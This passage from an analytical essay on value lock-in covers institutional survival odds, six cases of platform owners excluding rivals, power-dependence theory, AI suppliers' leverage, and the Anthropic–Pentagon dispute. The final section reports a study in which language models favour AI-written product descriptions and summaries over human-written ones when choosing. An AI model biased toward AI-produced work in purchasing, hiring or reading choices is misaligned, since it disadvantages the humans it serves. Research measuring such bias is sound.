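The group might still fail in any term. If pₖ is the chance that it fails during term k, having survived until then, its chance of surviving the first n terms is

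(1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)· … ·(1 − pₙ)

The table shows what happens when p₁ is 10 percent.

| Chance of failure per term | After 1,270 years | After 10,230 years | After 1.3 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, and terms stay at 10 years | 0.0002% | practically zero | practically zero | zero |
| 10%, and terms double | 48% | 35% | 17% | zero |
| 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, and terms double | 56% | 47% | 35% | zero |
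| Halves each term, and terms double | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

As with a falling yearly hazard, the group has some chance of lasting forever only if its failure chances add up to a finite number and none of them is 100 percent. The sum is 0.2 in the last row but grows without limit in the third.

Over a million years, it matters much more that the terms get longer than that the sum is finite. Even the group with a constant 10 percent chance of failure per term has a 17 percent chance of lasting that long, because it has to survive only 17 terms. But a constant 10 percent is a strong assumption, because the seventeenth term lasts 655,360 years, and the group's risk of failure during it would have to be about one in six million per year. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of permanently destroying civilization. At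 that rate, the group would have nearly an even chance of failing during the seventeenth term from disasters alone. They argue that a civilization run by AI could survive most such disasters by storing copies of everything important around the world and using energy sources that don't depend on sunlight.

Somebody has to use each term to prepare for the next, so this process fits a ruler or a company much better than a custom that nobody manages. Finnveden and colleagues describe a version that could be softer. People who were unsure what they wanted could reflect for hundreds of years and gradually become so confident that they were very unlikely to change their minds. There might be no particular moment when their values became locked in. It's less clear that this would keep working for a million years, since an argument they hadn't heard could still change their minds.

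### Immortal things that change anyway

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age biologically either, but programmers keep altering it, and it tends to decay.

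Proponents of lock-in have two main replies, both from Finnveden and colleagues. One is digital error correction. Suppose a computer stores several copies of a piece of information, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine. A future society could therefore preserve the exact text of a constitution or contents of an AI system for as long as it maintained the computers.

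Error correction doesn't address the kind of decay that Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* describes. He explains that software decays because programmers keep adapting it to new features, hardware and customers. These changes tie its parts together until further changes become too difficult, and eventually somebody replaces the whole system. This can happen even if every bit is stored correctly. Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction also can't stop an AI system's goals from shifting as it learns about the world.

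Their other reply is that an institution could bring back earlier copies of its AI system. When it faced a difficult decision, it could start several copies of the original system, give each a different summary of the situation, and let them discuss it. It could also return its working systems to a tested state at regular intervals. This would be a real advantage over human institutions, which can't consult their founders. But a copy from a thousand years ago would have to learn a great deal before it could judge a new problem, and what it learned might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues also say the institution could avoid a topic that kept causing trouble, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

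These replies are fairly persuasive for hard lock-in, where somebody has the motive and the power to reset systems and forbid certain inquiries. They are much less persuasive for soft lock-in. Individuals might choose to reset their own AI systems, but nobody would force others to do the same, and the habit of resetting would itself have to last.

Hanson's evidence also has a weakness, because all of it comes from a changing world. If software decays because programmers keep adapting it to new conditions, it might decay much less at technological maturity. It is hard to say how much less, because customers' wishes could change even if the technology didn't.

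AI systems that improve themselves face a similar problem. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a system is bound to go wrong over a billion successive changes to itself if each one carries an independent risk. The system's chance of avoiding failure would be practically zero if the risk per change were one in a million, and 37 percent if it were one in a billion. Yudkowsky's solution is for the system to prove each change correct before making it. Tomasik doubts that this is practical for systems that learn from data, because they are often too hard to interpret.

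### Competition among immortals

Hanson also argues that immortality wouldn't end competition. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Immortal people or AI systems with fixed values could gain and lose power, so the values that shaped the world would change even if nobody changed their mind. Tomasik adds that some of them would make luckier investments than others, and that weaker groups might join forces against whichever was strongest.

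The fourth condition for stability by default would remove only some sources of change. Even if all values were equally useful in competition, luck and alliances could still shift power. A lasting defensive advantage would prevent conquest, but groups could still lose power through bad investments.

Hanson thinks central control is more likely than competition to fix values. Competition might make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that this would happen much faster if central organizations could regulate competition. He is partly criticizing MacAskill's hope for a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity would be safe from disaster and could debate what to do next. Hanson fears that any organization strong enough to protect this debate could also end it.

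Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* complicates his own argument by pointing out that industries with very few firms innovate less and that empires have consistently risen and fallen. A world government would have no foreign rivals to overthrow it, but also none to keep it efficient or replace it if it failed. Central control might therefore remove one source of change while making collapse more likely. Even so, Hanson's argument is a good reason to think that the most durable lock-in would be hard to achieve.

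### Could competition settle on fixed values?

Assadi describes how competition alone could produce lasting stability. Farming spread even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, because farmland fed more people per acre and the larger groups tended to win fights over land. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity. In recent centuries, technology has changed so fast that competition has rarely had time to eliminate all but the most advantageous practice. If technology stopped changing, the practices that worked best with it could spread everywhere and stay.

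Whether this would be soft lock-in depends on what happens to people who do things differently. If they only made a poorer living, nobody would be stopping them. If their neighbors conquered them, as farmers often did to hunter-gatherers, force would help keep the practice in place.

Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between many groups, and a strong defensive advantage. If at least one of these is needed to stop it, the chance that competition decides the future is at least as high as the chance that all three are missing. Someone who put the chance of missing each one at 50 percent, given that the previous ones were missing, would get at least 12.5 percent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) expresses more doubt that competition would make a single kind of society inevitable, because future people will probably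 understand these pressures and could coordinate to resist them. Competition might also never settle if each practice were vulnerable to another and they kept replacing each other in a cycle.

Technological maturity could therefore lead to lasting values whether or not some values have a competitive advantage. If none do, the values people happen to hold at the time could persist, so early accidents would matter a great deal. If some do, those values could win out whatever values the society started with, and the result might last just as long without being path dependent.

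### Distance in space

If civilization spreads to other stars, soft lock-in will probably not keep it uniform. People on Earth share conventions largely because they deal with one another. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so someone who sent a message from one side to the other could wait 200,000 years for a reply. Settlers that far apart would lose nothing by adopting different conventions.

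Finnveden and colleagues think distant settlements could still share the same values if each expedition carried exact copies of them and a procedure agreed in advance for settling later differences. They also note that a civilization that wanted only to outlive the Earth could stay within a few neighboring solar systems, where messages would take only a few years. The first plan would need someone to make sure every expedition carried the copies and kept to them. The second would also need a way to stop others from traveling farther.

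Distance could still help a convention survive somewhere. Suppose 1,000 isolated settlements start with the same convention, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of keeping it for a million years. It is practically impossible that all of them would keep it, but some almost certainly would, 100 on average. A disaster or a new idea that ended the convention in one settlement might not reach the others for thousands of years.

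## How have platform owners used dependence to exclude rivals?

Change can also stop because someone blocks it. An incumbent can do this if its rivals depend on something it owns, such as a telephone network, an operating system or a messaging app. Products like these, which other companies build on or use to reach customers, are often called platforms. Six cases show how platform owners have used this dependence to exclude rivals, how long the exclusion lasted and what ended it.

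### AT&T and the telephone network

Alexander Graham Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies then set up local exchanges in the United States. By 1907 they served nearly half the country's telephones. But only AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, had a good long-distance network, and it usually refused to connect to exchanges that competed with its own. In 1913, to avoid an antitrust case, it agreed to open its long-distance lines to independents and to stop buying direct competitors. The agreement didn't require rival exchanges in the same town to connect with each other, and local monopolies soon replaced most of them.

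AT&T also forbade customers to attach equipment that it hadn't supplied. It even objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. Another device, the Carterfone, linked a telephone to a two-way radio so that people working in remote places could make calls. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, struck down AT&T's ban on such devices. AT&T then allowed other companies' equipment, but only if customers rented a protective device from AT&T. The FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards in the late 1970s.

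AT&T defended its ban on other companies' equipment by arguing that badly made devices could damage the network or injure its workers, so one company had to be responsible for the whole system. The FCC later set standards that dealt with the danger without giving AT&T control of the market, which suggests the ban went further than safety required. AT&T also said its long-distance profits kept local service cheap. This was at least partly true, since many local rates rose once long-distance competition arrived.

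The ban on attachments lasted more than half a century, and AT&T's dominance of long-distance calling lasted longer. In the 1970s a new company, MCI, could carry calls between cities by microwave radio, but it needed AT&T's local lines to reach homes and offices. AT&T refused or delayed many of these connections. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local companies on January 1, 1984. Those companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to about 55 percent a decade later.

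### IBM and compatible equipment

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Customers who had written programs for it would have had to rewrite them to switch to another manufacturer's machine. From the late 1960s, companies such as Telex and Memorex sold cheaper disk and tape drives that plugged into IBM's computers. They depended on IBM's customers and on IBM not changing the connection.

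IBM responded to rival makers of compatible disk drives by changing its prices and how drives connected to its computers. In 1970 it moved some of the electronics that controlled disk drives into one of its new computers, so rivals had to redesign their products to fit. In 1971 it offered discounts to customers who leased its drives for one or two years, with penalties for ending the lease early. It then raised the price of its central computers, which those rivals didn't sell.

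IBM said that it had cut prices and improved its products, as a competitor should, and that it had no duty to keep a connection unchanged for its rivals' benefit. US courts largely agreed. Telex won at trial in 1973 but lost on appeal in 1975. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. But the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, obtained a concession in 1984. IBM promised to publish, within about four months of announcing a product, the details that makers of compatible equipment needed.

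IBM never excluded its rivals completely. Several makers of compatible drives survived, and from 1975 Amdahl sold entire computers that ran IBM's software. Smaller computers then made these large mainframes less important. IBM built a personal computer in 1981 from other companies' parts and published most of the technical details, so other manufacturers could copy it. In 1987 it tried to regain control with a new internal design that rivals had to license. Compaq and other manufacturers agreed to extend the old design instead, and most customers stayed with them. IBM could no longer close the platform because the companies that depended on it could coordinate on an alternative.

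Customers who stayed with mainframes still depend on IBM. Amdahl and Hitachi stopped making compatible machines around 2000, so banks and governments that run old IBM software have practically no other source of new ones. Their lock-in has lasted about 60 years and continued after both IBM's exclusion of rivals and its dominance of computing ended.

### Microsoft and Netscape

In the late 1990s, Windows ran on more than 95 percent of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. A rival operating system would have needed thousands of programs to attract users, but developers had little reason to write them until it had users. In the antitrust case against Microsoft, the judges called this network effect the "applications barrier to entry".

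Netscape's web browser, Navigator, threatened to lower this barrier. If developers wrote programs for the browser instead of for Windows, the programs would run on any operating system that had the browser. But most of Netscape's potential users had Windows, so Netscape depended on Microsoft to reach them.

Microsoft let Netscape's browser, Navigator, run on Windows, but it gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and was slow to share technical information about Windows 95 with Netscape. It forbade computer makers to remove Internet Explorer's icon, and gave AOL and other internet providers a prominent place in Windows if they promoted Internet Explorer almost exclusively. Navigator's share of browser use fell from about 80 percent in early 1996 to roughly half two years later.

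Microsoft argued that a browser was a natural part of an operating system, and that its copyright allowed it to license Windows on whatever terms it liked. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington said the copyright argument bordered on frivolous, and compared it to claiming that nobody can be liable for what they do with their own baseball bat. The court thought it was enough for liability that Microsoft had closed off the most efficient ways for rivals to reach users, even though anyone could still download Navigator, a rival browser.

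The main restrictions lasted about six years. A trial judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order while upholding the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. Microsoft then agreed in a settlement to share technical information and not to punish computer makers for promoting rival software. This came too late for Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999. Windows still runs on most personal computers, but it matters less because so much software has moved to the web and to smartphones. A lack of apps had once held back Windows' rivals, and it later contributed to the failure of Microsoft's phone system.

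### Facebook and Vine

A new social app isn't much use to someone whose friends aren't on it. From 2007 Facebook let outside developers build apps that could, with a user's permission, read the user's list of Facebook friends and show which ones had already joined. New apps could grow much faster this way, and Facebook gained thousands of games and other services that gave people more reasons to visit.

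In January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, an app for sharing six-second videos. That day a Facebook executive proposed cutting off Vine's access to Facebook friend lists, and Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." A British parliamentary committee published the emails in 2018.

Facebook said that developers shouldn't be able to use its platform to copy its main features, and that other companies had similar rules. Facebook dropped the rule in December 2018, nearly two years after Twitter had closed Vine. The exclusion probably slowed Vine's growth but was unlikely to have been the main reason it failed. Vine attracted a very large audience anyway, then lost many of its most popular performers to services that allowed longer videos and offered better ways to earn money.

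No court ordered Facebook to restore access. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2020, partly over such exclusions. Judge James Boasberg ruled in 2021 that a company may generally refuse to help its competitors, and that these refusals were also too old to justify an order against them. The trial in 2025 was about Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Boasberg ruled for Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, because the FTC hadn't shown that Meta still had a monopoly. Looking at posts from friends made up only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent much of the rest watching the kind of videos that TikTok and YouTube also offer. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

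### Google's search defaults

Anyone can change the search engine on a phone or browser, but most people keep the default, and many don't know they can change it. Rival search engines therefore depend on companies such as Apple and Samsung to make them the default. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), about half of US searches passed through defaults that Google had secured with exclusive agreements, and another fifth came from copies of Chrome, Google's browser, that people had downloaded themselves.

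Google's first agreement with Apple, in 2002, left Apple free to offer other search engines. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be free to choose other defaults and still receive the money, but Google refused. Android phone makers had to install Google's search app and Chrome to get its app store, which customers expected phones to have. By 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year for distribution, almost four times all its other search costs combined.

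Google's payments to be the default search engine brought in searches, which provided data for improving the results and revenue for more payments. Google used 13 months of user data to train one part of its ranking system, and Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. The U.S. Department of Justice also describes Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive. Neeva could answer 60 percent of queries from its own index, but it closed within four years because it couldn't reach enough users. The payments also discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine.

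Google (2026) argues in its appeal that it won these agreements by having the best product. It already handled 80 percent of US searches in 2009, before the conduct at issue, and Apple considered Bing inferior. On Windows computers, where Microsoft makes Bing the default, 80 percent of searches go to Google. The Windows figure is strong evidence that defaults don't fully explain Google's share, although many Windows users had probably got used to Google elsewhere.

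*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports an experiment that partly supports both sides. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But a third of the people who were paid to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it afterwards, and many people whose default the researchers switched to Bing never switched back. Exclusive defaults may therefore protect Google partly by keeping people from discovering that they would be content with another search engine.

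In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside search results. By then Google had been the exclusive default search engine in Apple's browser for 19 years. Mehta entered the final judgment on December 5, 2025. The judgment lasts six years (Badini, 2025, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*).

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) still allows Google to pay to be the default, but each agreement must end within a year, and Apple must be free to choose a different default for each device. Google can't make phone makers install its search app, Chrome or its AI assistant in exchange for its app store. It must also share some of its search index and user data with approved competitors, and supply them with search results for five years. Competitors can use these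 results for up to 40 percent of their queries in the first year, and the limit then falls so that they have to build their own systems.

The judgment covers generative AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Mehta explains in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that he wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to AI. He refused to make Google sell Chrome. He also refused to ban payments for default status, mainly because the companies that receive the money might suffer, though he said he might reconsider if competition didn't recover.

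Both sides have appealed to the court that ruled on Microsoft in 2001. Google wants it to reverse the whole decision and especially objects to helping AI companies that are already thriving. The U.S. Department of Justice and a group of states want it to reconsider the payment ban, because Google can outbid everyone else with money it earned from its monopoly. In October 2026 both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

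The restrictions on Google's agreements took effect in February 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that by May Google hadn't had to share any data, because officials were still working out the terms. That month, more than five years after the Justice Department sued, Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that the sharing was still months away, so Google couldn't yet show that sharing would cause irreparable harm.

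### Meta and AI assistants on WhatsApp

WhatsApp is one of the main ways Europeans send messages, so an AI company that offers its assistant there can reach them without persuading them to install another app. Meta lets businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp, and until October 2025 its terms placed no limits on AI assistants. On October 15 it banned other companies' general-purpose assistants, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). This left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one available.

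The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the complaints came from the developer of the assistant Poke, the French startup Agentik and a Spanish company. On March 4, 2026, Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp but charged them a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban in practice. On June 9, it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 15.

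Meta said that it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission published its full decision in October. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that they put too much strain on its systems, and that the fee gave them meaningful access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

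Meta's first argument is fairly convincing for ChatGPT, which already has a popular app. It is much weaker for a small company whose assistant works mainly through messaging apps. Excluding both would probably do little to dislodge the largest assistants, but could make it harder for new assistants to join them.

The ban and the fee had lasted about eight months when the Commission intervened, while rivals were shut out for much longer in most of the other cases. The Commission acted before deciding whether Meta had broken the law because it thought the damage might be impossible to repair by the time it finished investigating. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that the Commission had last used this power in 2019. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta could be fined up to 10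 percent of its yearly revenue if it disobeys.

### Opening first and closing later

Facebook and WhatsApp fit a sequence in which the owner opens a platform, other companies come to depend on it, and the owner then closes it to those that have become rivals. Openness makes sense at first because outside products attract users. Once users have other reasons to stay, the owner loses less by removing an outside product, and gains more if it now sells a similar one. The owner doesn't need to have planned this from the beginning.

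The other four cases fit less well. AT&T kept its network closed until regulators opened it. IBM and Microsoft left their platforms open to nearly everyone but hindered the companies that threatened their profits. Google mostly bought exclusive access to other companies' products. Owners that never closed their platforms rarely end up in court, so these cases are a biased sample and can't be used to estimate how often an open platform later closes.

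How a platform's owner treats the few products that could replace its own is a better sign of whether the platform will stay open than the number of outside products it hosts. Facebook still had thousands of apps when it cut off Vine.

Amazon has asked a court to help close its platform, whereas in the other cases governments or rivals asked courts to open one. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon, which offers its own shopping assistants, sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of breaking computer-crime laws by disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and ignoring requests to stop. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from customers' accounts, reasoning that it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put this order on hold. If courts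 accept such claims, people could lose the right to let a competitor's software use their own accounts, and the state would enforce the exclusion.

### Courts or new technology?

The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that the cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft made room for new industries, even when the government didn't win outright. In *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (2003), the economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston reviewed the major monopoly cases and found little evidence that they had helped consumers. Many who share their doubts think new technology would have bypassed these monopolies anyway, and sooner than the courts could act.

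AT&T is the best evidence that legal intervention can open a market to rivals. Microwave radio made it cheap to carry calls between cities, but MCI could reach most customers only because regulators and courts made AT&T connect its calls. Competition grew fastest where the antitrust settlement required equal connections for rivals. Local telephone monopolies mostly survived until mobile phones and cable companies offered another way to reach people's homes.

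IBM's decline supports the view that a platform owner can lose its dominance without losing an antitrust case, since the US government dropped its suit and personal computers spread anyway. But IBM began charging separately for software in 1969, the year the government sued, and this helped independent software companies get started. It isn't clear how much the lawsuit influenced IBM's decision.

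The Microsoft case is harder to judge. The settlement had little effect on Windows' share of personal computers, and smartphones did far more to reduce its importance. But Google grew while Microsoft was under legal supervision, and Microsoft might otherwise have made Google's search engine hard to reach from Internet Explorer. Bill Gates said in 2019 that Microsoft would have won the market for phone operating systems if the case hadn't distracted it. This somewhat supports Wu's view, though Gates had an obvious reason to blame the lawsuit for his company's failure in that market.

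TikTok overtook much of Facebook's business without help from a court. It recommends videos by strangers, so it could grow without a list of each user's friends, which Facebook had withheld from Vine. In the Google case, chatbots have given people a new way to find information, and Google says their success proves that chatbots don't need its data. The U.S. Department of Justice fears that Google will use its monopoly profits to suppress chatbots before they can compete fully. Both claims could be partly right, since ChatGPT grew very large without Google's defaults, while Gemini has grown partly because of its place on Android phones.

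These disagreements partly depend on whether the new technology has to reach users through the old platform. TikTok didn't need Facebook's permission and makers of personal computers didn't need mainframes, but MCI needed AT&T's local lines, Netscape needed Windows users, and some small AI companies need WhatsApp. When a newcomer needs the incumbent, the incumbent has time to exclude it before the newcomer's product is good enough to draw people away, and legal intervention matters much more. The intervention also has to come early, because a ruling made after the newcomer has closed only helps later entrants.

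None of the six exclusions lasted a century. That is weak evidence about what would happen over a thousand years, because each company faced courts it didn't control and couldn't prevent new inventions.

| Platform | What rivals needed | How long exclusion lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Connection to its network | More than 50 years | FCC rulings and the 1984 break-up |
| IBM | A stable connection to its computers | About 14 years, never complete | Its 1984 promise to the European Commission, and smaller computers |
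| Microsoft | Access to Windows users | About 6 years | The 2001 ruling and the settlement, too late for Netscape |
| Facebook | Users' lists of friends | 4 years, until Vine closed | Nothing in time to help Vine |
| Google | Default placement | About 20 years | The 2025 judgment, now under appeal |
| WhatsApp | Access to its users | About 8 months before the order | A temporary EU order in June 2026 |

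## How could dependence on AI become power to block alternatives?

Platform owners could exclude rivals because the rivals needed something they owned. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, turned this idea into a general theory. One party depends on another more if it badly wants what the other supplies, and less if it can get the same thing elsewhere. The cost of switching to an alternative makes the alternative worth less. If D(B on A) is B's dependence on A, then A's power over B is

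P(A over B) = D(B on A)

where power means the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome.

Suppose an AI assistant is worth $1,000 a year more to a small business than it costs. The next best assistant is worth $900 more than it costs, and switching to it would take $50 of work. Losing the first assistant would cost the business $150 in the first year, which is roughly the most the supplier could make the business give up. With no alternative, the most would be $1,000. Soft lock-in therefore always creates some leverage, even if the supplier never uses it.

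The supplier also depends on the customer, because it wants the customer's money. Emerson thought that very unequal relationships were unstable, because a party that feels the other's power will try to need the other less, find alternatives or join forces with others. Compaq and other computer makers joined forces to create an alternative when they extended IBM's old design instead of paying to use its new one. But Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that obeying hurts less. This leaves the imbalance as it was and tends to make the relationship last, so a society that has stopped minding its supplier's rules has little reason to look for another supplier.

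### Control of a hub, and a threat people believe

The economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to countries in 1945. As Barry Eichengreen explains, Hirschman showed how a dominant state could arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. By the late 1930s, for example, more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for only about 1 percent of Germany's.

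*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extends this from pairs of countries to networks. Many networks have a few hubs with far more connections than anything else. A state with authority over a hub can use it to watch what others do (the panopticon effect) or to cut them off (the chokepoint effect). The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send one another payment instructions, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks on EU orders. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no comparable legal means of cutting other countries off.

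Farrell and Newman think such imbalances of power last, whereas the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected them to shrink as new connections filled the gaps in a network. Russia and China have both built alternatives to SWIFT since 2014, as Emerson would have predicted, but most international banks still use SWIFT.

AI suppliers could have both kinds of power, since they can often see what customers ask and can close their accounts. But if three companies offer equally good models, none of them can do much more to a customer than make it switch. A government with authority over all three could do far more. Using models from several suppliers therefore protects a company outside the US against OpenAI, Anthropic or Google individually, but much less against the US government, because all three are American.

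Leverage also requires a threat that people believe. Suppose an AI supplier earns $10 million a year from each of 50 government agencies, and would gain another $4 million a year from each one that agreed to exclude its competitors. If one agency refuses, cutting it off would lose the supplier $10 million a year, so the agency might reasonably expect the supplier to back down. But if the example persuades the other 49 agencies to comply, the supplier gains $196 million a year. A threat to one customer among many is more believable than a threat to all of them, because cutting them all off would ruin the supplier too.

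### Suppliers that restrict their customers

The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already forbid customers from using a model's output to develop competing models. This is understandable, because a rival could otherwise copy expensive work cheaply. But copying is one of the main ways that followers catch up, so strict enforcement would make a leader harder to replace.

They have also cut customers off. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf continued operating by using other companies' models and accessing Claude through other providers. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Anthropic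 restored direct access after a different company bought Windsurf in July. Anthropic did use leverage over Windsurf, but that leverage was fairly weak because Windsurf had alternatives. A small company whose product worked with only one model might have closed, much as Meta's ban on rival assistants threatened companies that reached their users through WhatsApp.

A supplier could also make it harder to leave by refusing to release a customer's stored conversations, custom instructions or records of what the customer's AI agents have done. Some places limit this by law. For example, the EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move their data and bans switching charges from January 2027. But moving the data may not be enough. An agent that has spent five years learning how an office works may depend on a particular model to interpret its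 notes, and a replacement could take months to become as useful.

### Governments that treat suppliers as instruments or threats

A government can block an alternative even if no supplier wants to. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest case so far. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

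In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said the Pentagon would otherwise declare it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would treat as essential the same product that the first threat treated as a security risk.

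Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3.

The Pentagon argued that the government, not a private company, should decide how the military uses lawful tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also said that because nobody can fully inspect how an AI model works, it had to trust the supplier to keep the model sound, and it no longer trusted Anthropic. Anthropic replied that its tests had shown Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance when they wrote the existing laws. It said the government was punishing it for expressing these views in public. It had repeatedly offered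 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose such broad penalties.

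The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the ruling, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

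On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Anthropic had little leverage over the Pentagon, which was evidently not very locked in to one model. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other suppliers, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Claude. The Pentagon could also influence companies that depended on it, so Anthropic stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*,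 lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, which would extend the exclusion beyond military work.

The appeals court's reasoning matters for lock-in because it could apply to other suppliers. Every large AI model is hard to inspect, so a future secretary could probably make much the same argument about any company that had lost the Pentagon's trust. Suppliers may respond by accepting whatever terms the government wants, which would leave agencies with several suppliers all offering the same terms.

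A government can also reasonably insist on being free to use and replace its AI tools, since this too guards against lock-in. If the military came to rely on one company's AI, that company's rules could determine which operations an elected government was able to carry out. The government could protect itself by buying from several suppliers and refusing contracts it dislikes. Barring other companies from dealing with a supplier goes much further.

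### AI systems that favor AI

AI systems could also put alternatives at a disadvantage if people let them choose what to buy, whom to hire or which work to read. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a model. With product descriptions by GPT-4, models chose the item with the AI-written description about 89 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges. With summaries of scientific papers, the figures were about 78 percent for models and 61 percent for humans. Because the human judges chose the AI-written text less often, it is less likely that this text was simply better, but there were only 13 judges.

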